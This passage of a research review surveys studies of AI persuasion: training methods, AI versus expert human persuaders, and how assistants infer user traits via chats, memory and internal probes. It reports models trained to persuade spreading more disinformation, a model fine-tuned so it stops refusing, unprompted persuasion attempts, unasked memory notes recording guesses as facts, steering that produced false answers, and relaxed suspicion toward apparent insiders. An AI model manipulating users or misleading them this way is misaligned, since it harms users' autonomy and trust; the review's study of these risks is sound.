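*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) compared stages of training in a smaller experiment, in which 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. Some of the texts came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing persuasive requests. Further fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage, preference optimization, trained the model to favor the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim, and added only 0.03 standard deviations.

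The two studies made quite different comparisons, although this result looks like the reverse of the 2025 one, where fine-tuning failed and learning to rank replies succeeded. The Llama models in the 2025 study could already converse and argue a case before persuasion training. The model that Dalmiere and colleagues started from had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so it had much more to learn from examples of ordinary argument. Their preference stage also reused data from the previous stage. I would not put much weight on Dalmiere and colleagues' study alone, because it was not preregistered and, unlike most other experiments, found GPT-4 no more persuasive than neutral text.

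### Training on simulated listeners

Measuring how far people change their minds is slow and expensive, so most research on reinforcement learning for persuasion uses a second language model as the listener. These studies show how training can affect a model's persuasiveness with a simulated audience, but the effect on people may differ.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini. The simplest method was to fine-tune each model on whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred. A second method also taught it to predict the audience's reasons. In the sales task, the simulated customers preferred the pitches of a Llama model trained by the second method to those of the original model 55.9% of the time. Unusually, El and Zou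 also checked this result with people, who chose the trained model's pitch at nearly the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

Training the model to imitate successful examples worked here, though it had failed in the political conversations. The training signal was probably much cleaner here because 20 listeners compared two messages about the same thing, whereas each political conversation had only one listener and no competing version to compare it with.

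As in the human study, accuracy fell. Harmful content such as misrepresentation and disinformation became more common in nine out of ten of El and Zou's cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's posts became more accurate, so gains in persuasiveness don't always reduce accuracy.

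In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) rewarded a persuader after each turn for how much a simulated listener's agreement had shifted. Their results resemble those of the 2025 human study. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuning on successful conversations raised the average shift in agreement only from 11.8 to 12.5 points, while reinforcement learning raised it to 14.6. Adding a component that predicted the listener's objections raised it to 17.5, compared with 12.5 for GPT-4o.

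The same experiment shows why results from simulated listeners need care. Reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's score from 8.4 to 14.7 points against the kind of listener it had trained with, but lowered it from 21.5 to 16.2 against Phi-4, a listener it had not trained with. A Llama model trained in the same way improved against both. Training can evidently teach a model what works on one listener instead of how to persuade in general, and people differ from these simulated listeners far more than the listeners differ from each other.

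Two other projects studied what a persuasive model should learn from. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used the economic theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender influences a rational receiver by choosing what information to reveal. Reinforcement learning made a 3-billion-parameter model significantly better at this. The study's 45 human participants judged only whether the simulated receivers reacted plausibly, so it didn't test whether the model could persuade people. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, wanted to reward individual replies, since a conversation's outcome doesn't show which reply caused it. After every turn, they estimated the simulated listener's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and rewarded the persuader accordingly.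 This method can't be used on human listeners, although frequent survey questions might be a rough substitute.

Training can also affect whether a model tries to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on harmless persuasive material attempted persuasion more often without being asked, including on harmful topics. The study did not measure whether these attempts would change anyone's mind.

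## How AI persuaders compare with skilled people

A model that moves opinion by 10 points may or may not be a good persuader, depending on how far a person could have moved the same audience. Until mid-2025, the evidence suggested that models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared models directly with human persuaders or human-written messages. Across 12 comparisons, models were more persuasive by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

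The 12 results differed a good deal, and about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues looked at three possible causes: the model, the topic, and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. None was significant alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. Compared with human persuaders, models did better in conversations than in single messages.

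The 82% is weak evidence, because the analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that the analysis may fit noise. The studies also overlap too little to separate the causes. In these studies, the GPT-3 models only wrote single messages, and the Claude models only held conversations. GPT-4 did both, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were stories about health. After adjusting for format and subject, the analysis ranks the GPT-3 models above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues used random assignment to show that conversation makes models more persuasive. But the meta-analysis can't establish how much conversation helps models relative to people, who may also be more persuasive when they can reply.

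### Persuaders with money at stake

A tie between AI and human persuaders also means little if the humans weren't trying. Someone who earns a flat fee for an online task has little reason to argue hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore paid their human persuaders for success. They gave 888 participants a quiz of ten two-choice questions and rewarded correct answers. Some participants took the quiz alone. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human persuader, who earned money whenever the quiz taker picked the assigned answer. For each question, the assigned answer was randomly set to be right or wrong.

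People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. When Claude argued for correct answers, accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points, and when it argued for wrong ones, accuracy fell by 15.1. The human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction, so Claude's effect was one and a half to two times as large.

On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude's suggestion about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but the gap shrank by roughly a point with each further question. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it was better at misleading people.

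Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14. Liu and colleagues looked for features of the text that might explain Claude's lead, and the best candidate was words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely." Length predicted persuasion less clearly once they accounted for these words. They hadn't planned this analysis. A quiz question with one right answer may also give persuaders less opportunity to present a lot of evidence than a political question does.

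In comparisons before 2026, AI also performed about as well as experts. In an experiment with 4,955 people, *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* found that GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as those of persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of its 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. But outside raters decided the winners, and a person can think one side argued better without changing their own mind.

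### Champions and canvassers

The most demanding comparison is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published in June 2026 and have since revised. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations, in which 295 people and several leading AI models tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first three, the persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy or allowing more immigration. Participants did not know whether they were talking with a person or an AI. The AI models all had instructions to lead with information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

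The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. For the first, they held a four-round tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. The second was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue for. The third was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

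| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
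| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | About 16 hours of paid research in total, 25 earlier conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' effect was nearly twice that of random laypeople, so selection, money and preparation clearly help people persuade. The debaters still fell well short of the AI, which led on all ten positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among participants who started out less favorable to the position. The canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners, perhaps because they had mostly asked for donations rather than argued about policy.

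No individual was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI's average either. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI. But each persuader had only about 8 to 25 conversations, depending on the group, so the researchers pulled the individual estimates toward the group average to avoid mistaking luck for talent. This adjustment would also understate the ability of an exceptional persuader. The results make it unlikely that such people are common among champion debaters, but they can't show that none exists.

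Coaching made little difference. The returning debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their estimated improvement in a direct before-and-after comparison was 1.0 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

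### Asking for a share of £1

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with one of 18 canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about an unrelated subject, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers worked for AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

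In the June version of the paper, Claude raised giving by 17.2 points, or about 17 pence per person, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4. Claude's lead was 10.8 points (interval 6.4 to 15.1). In the revised version, Claude's gain was 14.7 points, within the first version's margin of error. Hackenburg and colleagues originally described Claude as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the lead, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from zero to 12.8 points.

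Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the paper overstates this result, since gifts of a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. AppcoUK's record supports the objection, as the firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. The participants were also giving from a £1 bonus provided by the researchers, rather than from money they had brought with them. This is a good reason not to extend the result to large donations, but it doesn't explain why Claude did better than the canvassers, who were asking for the same small sums.

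### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a slower version of the AI to the second experiment, with targets of 51 words per reply and a 92-second wait. Models are bad at hitting an exact length, so the researchers changed the requested length each day to correct the running average. For example, if the first 40% of conversations had averaged 60 words against a goal of 54, they would have asked for 50 words in the rest.

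The slower AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal one and no longer outperformed the coached debaters. The difference between them was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

Judging by their ratings, participants seem to have missed the information most. They rated the slower AI about 12 points lower than the normal one for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell only about half as much, and the slower AI seemed more human to them.

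The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. It may also underestimate what an AI can do in 50 words, because the instruction to lead with facts had worked in conversations without a length limit. A story or a well-chosen question might work better in a short reply. But the chat interface may have held people back too. They couldn't paste in text or start typing until their partner had replied, whereas a campaign worker sending text messages could use prepared answers.

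### What the extra claims were worth

The slower AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the normal one. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasive effect. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims would reduce the effect by 7.5 points (25 × 0.30), but the actual reduction was 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, and the wait itself may have had an effect, but it suggests that the thirtieth claim in a conversation adds less than the fifth.

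Hackenburg and colleagues relate persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so a 4.2-point difference works out to about 2.6 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the AI would need another 37 claims to gain the next 2.6 points.

Claim density measured this way can account for most or all of the AI's lead. The researchers predicted participants' final opinions from the logarithm of the number of claims and whether the persuader was human. When they excluded the slower AI from the data, people were an estimated 0.9 points less persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims (−3.0 to 1.1). When they included it, people were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive (−0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference is statistically significant.

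The debaters may have made better use of their claims than the AI did. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. The slower AI made 12 claims in messages of similar length and only tied with them. If each doubling of claims added 2.6 points, the AI should have been more than 3 points ahead. Perhaps the debaters chose facts that mattered more to the listener, or persuaded partly in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure.

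### Whether speed is a skill

If persuasive skill is the effect a persuader can produce with a given audience in a given setting, then the AI's greater speed was part of its skill. A chess program's victory likewise counts even though the program examined more positions than its opponent could. The AI also fitted more facts than the debaters into the same number of words, even though they had done 16 hours of research, so its advantage was not just fast typing.

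The source of AI's lead over skilled people helps predict where it will hold. Better judgment about what to write would help in a phone call or a two-minute pitch, but an advantage in volume requires a setting where the persuader can deliver a lot of information and the listener will take it in.

Any advantage from writing more may also have little room to grow. The typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes and had six turns. Six replies of 294 words make about 1,760 words, which take more than seven minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. Participants therefore already spent about half the conversation reading, and they also needed time to write. They would soon struggle to keep up with a model that wrote twice as much. To become more persuasive, the model would have to choose better claims or fit them more closely to the reader.

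### Typed conversations with strangers

The participants were also unusually willing to read. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that people in these experiments volunteer their attention for long, information-dense conversations, while a canvasser has to win people's attention before they close the door. The researchers paid participants around £12 an hour, and some of the AI's advantage probably depends on an audience willing to read several 300-word messages about the state pension age.

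Every persuader was also a stranger, so the results don't show that an AI would beat a trusted friend or doctor. The results are limited to text, too. An AI speaking aloud at a normal pace would lose much of its advantage in how much it can say, and a person's warmth or standing might matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that moving beyond text would help human persuaders much, because earlier studies found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive in video than in text, and that high-quality listening in video conversations did not increase persuasion.

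AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers in one study with real financial stakes. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined calls to borrowers who had fallen behind on their payments. Switching to human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers first called by an AI had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people, and they were more likely to miss later payments. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to an AI may feel less binding. The calls predate the models in the 2026 experiments, and newer voice systems may do better, but more facts and faster replies would not necessarily make borrowers feel bound by a promise to an AI.

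## What an assistant can infer about a user from conversation

A persuader has to know something about a reader to tailor an argument to them. An assistant's model of a user may be a page of saved notes, or it may exist only as patterns of numbers inside the network as it processes a conversation. Either kind can be wrong, and either can affect replies without the assistant mentioning it.

A user model combines what users state outright with what the system infers from their wording and the topics they raise. Memory features carry both over from earlier conversations. Outside data, such as an account profile, can add facts that never came up in conversation. For example, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *User awareness in frontier models* that the coding tool Claude Code puts the user's email address into the text the model reads. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher,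 some leading models became less suspicious of potentially harmful requests.

A system may try to infer a user's traits, beliefs and values, or susceptibilities. Traits include age, income and personality. Beliefs and values, such as a religion or a view on taxes, are closer to what a persuader wants to change. A susceptibility is a tendency to respond to a particular kind of appeal. For example, a story may move someone more than a statistic does. Most research has measured how well systems infer traits, which are the easiest of the three to check against a questionnaire.

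### Clues in a short message

Suppose a user writes: "My lease is up in August and our youngest starts school in September. I need something that'll do the school run and still get me to the ward for a 7 a.m. start. My brother-in-law loves his electric, but he's got a driveway. What would I actually save?"

The user said that a car lease is ending and a child is about to start school. "Ward" and the early start suggest a hospital job, and "school run" suggests Britain. A user whose youngest child is four or five is unlikely to be 20 or 65. The remark about the driveway implies that the user doesn't have one and would find it hard to charge a car at home. The last question is weak evidence that the user is susceptible to arguments about cost, since nearly everyone asks what a car costs.

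Probability theory gives a rule for how far a clue should shift a guess:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue if the guess is right ÷ chance of the clue if it is wrong)

If one user in 21 works in a hospital, the odds that a given user does are 1 to 20. If hospital workers are 60 times as likely as other people to write about getting to "the ward," a user who does so has odds of 60 to 20, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. If hospital workers are also three times as likely to mention a 7 a.m. start, that second clue raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. But the second step is valid only if the two clues are independent among hospital workers and among everyone else. A system that counts overlapping clues separately will be overconfident.

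A language model learns from its training text which words tend to go with which kinds of people, without carrying out this calculation explicitly. It learns stereotypes in the same way.

### Before there were chat logs

Researchers inferred personality from online behavior well before chatbots were common. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) predicted the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from the pages people had liked on Facebook. The predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for ratings by friends and family. A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in scores (0.56 squared).

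That method had to learn from tens of thousands of people with known scores, but a language model can guess without such examples. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Human labelers had supplied the correct answers after reading the profiles, so the test covered only what a careful reader could work out.

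Personality was harder to infer. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could estimate people's Big Five traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with self-reported scores, which means they accounted for about 8% of the variation in those scores.

### A thousand ChatGPT histories

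*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the users' messages, 34.5% contained personal information, mostly about work, education, habits and mood. The researchers then removed every message a model flagged as stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer age, gender and country from the rest.

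They scored the results with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When the model answered "Pakistan," it was right 98% of the time (precision), but it identified only 53% of the Pakistani users (recall), giving an F1 of 0.69. The table shows averages across groups, weighted by group size.

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional machine learning | Llama 3.3 70B |
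|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model was much better than the alternatives at inferring country and barely better at inferring age. The filter left in some obvious clues to country, namely local currencies and the Brazilian users' Portuguese. For half of the users whose gender or country the model got right and kept right, it needed no more than the first 5% of their history.

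A group of 212 Indian participants also donated their Google and YouTube histories and answered more questions. ChatGPT logs gave the best results for age, education and voting preference, while search histories were better for gender, religion and income. Voting preference, age and income were the hardest to infer, scoring 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 with ChatGPT logs. The score for gender was 0.88, but 174 of the 212 were men, and a program that always answered "male" would have scored 0.74.

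### Stereotyped errors

The model took 165 of the 360 women in the larger sample for men, and it didn't put any of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its answers and found four recurring assumptions: that people who discuss technical topics are men, that technically skilled people are Westerners, that people fluent in English are American, and that people with contemporary interests are young. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are often unreliable, but here the errors fit the explanations. For example, when the model placed users outside the four countries, it nearly always chose the United States or Britain.

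A stereotype can raise average accuracy and still lead to wrong guesses about the people it doesn't fit. Two thirds of the sample were men, so leaning toward "male" was often right. But the same tendency leads to a confident mistake about a woman who writes software, and an assistant that relied on it would adapt its arguments as if she were a man.

### Personality in ordinary chats

Evidence that personality can be inferred from real chat logs remains weak. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) reports on a small language model trained to sort people into three levels of each trait, using 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users. The model beat random guessing only in some cases. For extraversion, chats about relationships and personal reflection improved accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline. If the baseline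 was one in three, accuracy was 48%, and the model was still wrong more than half the time.

*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), published by Euronews, reports that the study's top accuracy was 61% and that longer histories helped. The 61% is hard to interpret without knowing how people were spread across the three levels. If 55% were in the middle, always guessing "middle" would be nearly as accurate.

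A chatbot can learn more about a user's personality if it asks. In an experiment with a GPT-4 chatbot, *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) reported an average correlation with questionnaire scores of 0.44 when the chatbot tried to elicit relevant information, and 0.22 in a more natural conversation. These correlations correspond to about 20% and 5% of the variation in scores. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 for a guided conversation. Participants thought the conversation had described them as accurately as a standard questionnaire, even on the two traits where the two methods gave significantly different results. A user's feeling of being understood is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot's model of them is right.

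Results without such guidance are less impressive. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) used transcripts of 555 real interviews and found limited agreement between LLM ratings and people's own scores. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) tested five models on three collections of text and found no consistently reliable setup. Part of the problem is that most conversations with an assistant reveal little about personality. A request for help with a spreadsheet, for example, doesn't show whether the user is extraverted.

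### What memory features keep

Some assistants save notes about a user and read them in later conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 such notes from 80 ChatGPT users. Only 4% followed a detectable request to remember something, and ChatGPT created the rest unasked. Similarly, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 95% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic.

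About half of the notes (52%) contained psychological information. Most of these recorded a desire (a preference, wish or goal), while others recorded intentions, emotions or beliefs. One note mentioned a fear of failure in career decisions. A note like this is probably more useful to a persuader than an age bracket, because it describes something the user cares about. An assistant can also use it to help the user better.

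Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the notes as directly grounded in what users wrote. They based that figure on how many of a note's words appear in the user's history, which is a lenient test because any long history will contain common words. In a better test, they had GPT-4o assess whether each note followed from the conversation. It rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to.

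The weaker notes show how ChatGPT can record a guess as a fact. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, it saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. This is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been asking for a friend's party, and nothing in memory marks the note as a guess.

A system can record how uncertain it is about each inference. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model list a user's attributes, with a reason and a confidence score for each. Attributes the user states explicitly get 0.9 or more, and very speculative inferences get less than 0.3. These scores are useful only if about 80% of the attributes scored at 0.8 turn out to be true, and likewise for other scores. A model that counts overlapping clues twice will give scores that are too high.

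### Reading a user model inside the network

An assistant without saved notes may still represent its user internally. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for information about the user in these numbers with a linear probe, a simple formula that they train to predict an attribute:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

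Here the x's are the activations, the w's are weights learned from labeled examples, and σ converts the sum into a probability. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information about the attribute.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They trained the probes on 13,900 artificial conversations in which language models played users with assigned attributes. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

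A probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. To find out, Chen and colleagues changed the activations while the model wrote its reply, a technique called steering:

x′ = x + N × v

The vector v points in the direction that the probe associates with an attribute such as high status, and N sets how strongly to steer. The researchers tried 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and asked GPT-4 to match each of two replies to the setting that produced it. With the best probes, GPT-4 succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Steering changed the substance of replies as well as their tone. The model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

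The researchers also showed these readings to 19 people on a live dashboard while they chatted. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, and were less accurate for women than for men. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have done better, at 86%, because all 19 participants had college degrees, 11 were women, and presumably all were between 18 and 64, the dashboard's category for adults.

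### A model of the user or of the user's words

Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's creators, asked in a talk whether such a probe detects a wealthy user or just words associated with wealth, as when someone mentions owning a Rolls-Royce. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested this by training a simple classifier on the wording of the same artificial conversations, with no access to the Llama model. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The conversations were written to display each attribute, so the labels were practically visible in the text. Garg points out that the probes' accuracy therefore can't establish that the model has a user model, though the result doesn't prove that it lacks one.

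This criticism applies less to the steering results, which are separate evidence. They show that a direction linked to status affects what the model writes, but steering along that direction might only make the model produce words associated with poverty, without making it represent the user as poor.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used real conversations rather than artificial users, along with a set of adversarial prompts. They asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about the person writing. They then compressed each model's activations into 128 numbers and inserted those numbers into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained the compression until the second copy gave nearly the same answers about the user as the first.

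Editing the 128 numbers changed what the model inferred. In Llama 3.1 8B, it switched 78% of the answers about an attribute to the intended value, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random change of the same size. The edits were imprecise and also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes. They affected ordinary replies too, such as a film recommendation.

Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.98 or 0.99 on more examples of the same kind but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. These scores measure how well a probe predicts the model's own inference, which may be wrong about the person. When there was little evidence about the user, all three models tended to infer, with low confidence, that the user was male, European, middle-income and apolitical.

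### From traits to what would persuade someone

Knowing a person's traits helps a persuader only if people with different traits respond to different appeals. Suppose that extraversion correlates at 0.3 with how much better a person responds to stories than to statistics, and that a system's estimate of extraversion correlates at 0.3 with actual extraversion, about what Peters and Matz found for personality. If the estimate is related to this difference in response only through the trait, the two correlate at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the estimate accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Even a perfect measure of extraversion would account for only 9%.

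A persuader may not need to know the trait at all, because a conversation can reveal more directly what matters to someone. The user with the brother-in-law has practically said that where to charge an electric car is the objection a persuader must answer, which a personality test would not have revealed.

*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a system can infer a user's susceptibility to persuasion. It used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The system searches a user's past posts for relevant ones, summarizes them in a profile, and predicts whether a given reply will persuade that user. With Llama 3.3 70B as the predictor, the method raised F1 from 33% to 47%. The useful profiles varied with the context instead of relying on fixed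 attributes, which fits the idea that knowing a person's demographics is a poor substitute for knowing their views on the subject.

A score of 47% still leaves many mistakes, and people on this forum have volunteered to have their minds changed. The data also show only how each person reacted to the replies they received, not whether a different appeal would have worked better on them.

An assistant could also watch for signs of success during the conversation. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained probes on a model's activations to estimate the listener's personality, detect the persuader's strategy and identify where persuasion succeeded or failed. A persuader with this information could drop an argument that wasn't working, even if it couldn't have predicted the failure.

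A direct test would have a system predict which of several appeals will work best on each participant. Researchers would randomly give half the participants the predicted appeal and the other half the appeal that works best on average. The difference in persuasive effect would show how much the system's knowledge of individual susceptibilities improves persuasion. None of these studies ran such a test. Whether tailored messages persuade better in practice is a separate question from whether a user model is accurate.

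The gain from tailoring appeals could be small even for a system that predicts well which appeal will persuade each person. If two appeals work equally well on average, but each person responds 2 points more to one than to the other, a system that picks the better appeal for 60% of people beats a coin flip by only 0.2 points (0.10 × 2). A system that is always right beats it by 1 point. Large gains would require people to differ greatly in what persuades them, as well as a system that can tell them apart.

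## What a persuader gains by understanding more than the listener

The assistant helping with the car purchase has a model of the buyer and also knows far more about cars than the buyer does. The buyer may not know what the assistant has inferred about them, whether a manufacturer pays for recommendations, or which arguments have persuaded other buyers. The understanding gap is the difference between what an assistant knows about the user and the subject and what the user knows about the assistant and the subject. It has four parts, which grow for different reasons.

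The gap in subject knowledge between model and user widens as models improve, because users don't learn at the same pace. A user can narrow it by reading, checking or asking more questions, though nobody has time to do that for every subject. Users still know more about some matters; a car buyer, for example, knows better than any model how hard it is to park on their street.

An assistant learns more about a user through better inference, memory features and longer relationships. Burtell and Woodside cite a study in which users of the companion chatbot Replika soon felt comfortable sharing intimate details of their lives. People can withhold details or delete saved notes, but they usually can't see what an assistant has inferred from everything else.

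The assistant's aims are whatever its training and instructions push it toward. This part of the gap in understanding need not widen as models improve, since a more capable model doesn't necessarily have more to hide. But a single user can do little to narrow it, because a slanted answer can look just like an honest one. Finding the slant may require disclosure by the developer or an outsider's comparison of thousands of answers.

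How much a persuader knows about what worked in other conversations depends more on how many conversations it can draw on and how their effects were measured than on the model's ability. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on tens of thousands of conversations, and a company with a popular assistant could record far more, while each user sees only their own.

### The prosecutor and the judge

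Economists have worked out how much a persuader can gain by controlling what a listener learns, even when the listener reasons perfectly. The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge wants the right verdict. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to carry out and must report the result honestly. The judge knows which investigation it was and why the prosecutor chose it.

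With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With one that fully reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with a sloppier investigation, such as a forensic test that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven innocent ones:

chance of an incriminating result = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

chance of guilt given that result = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

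An incriminating result is therefore just strong enough for a conviction, and it occurs 60% of the time. The table shows what happens to 100 defendants.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted (of 30) | Innocent convicted (of 70) | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 70% |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 30% | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 30 | 30 | 60% | 70% |

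The sloppy test works because bad news costs the prosecutor nothing. A judge who would have acquitted anyway merely becomes surer of it.

No investigation can produce convictions in more than 60% of cases. Evidence raises a rational judge's belief in guilt in some cases and lowers it in others, but the average has to stay at the starting value of 0.3. If the judge convicts in a share c of cases, with a belief of at least 0.5 each time, those cases contribute at least 0.5 × c to the average, so c can't exceed 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. More generally, the highest possible conviction rate is the starting probability of guilt divided by the judge's threshold for convicting, as long as the threshold is larger.

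The judge in this example is right 70% of the time, the same as with no evidence, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation.

### What a user model is worth

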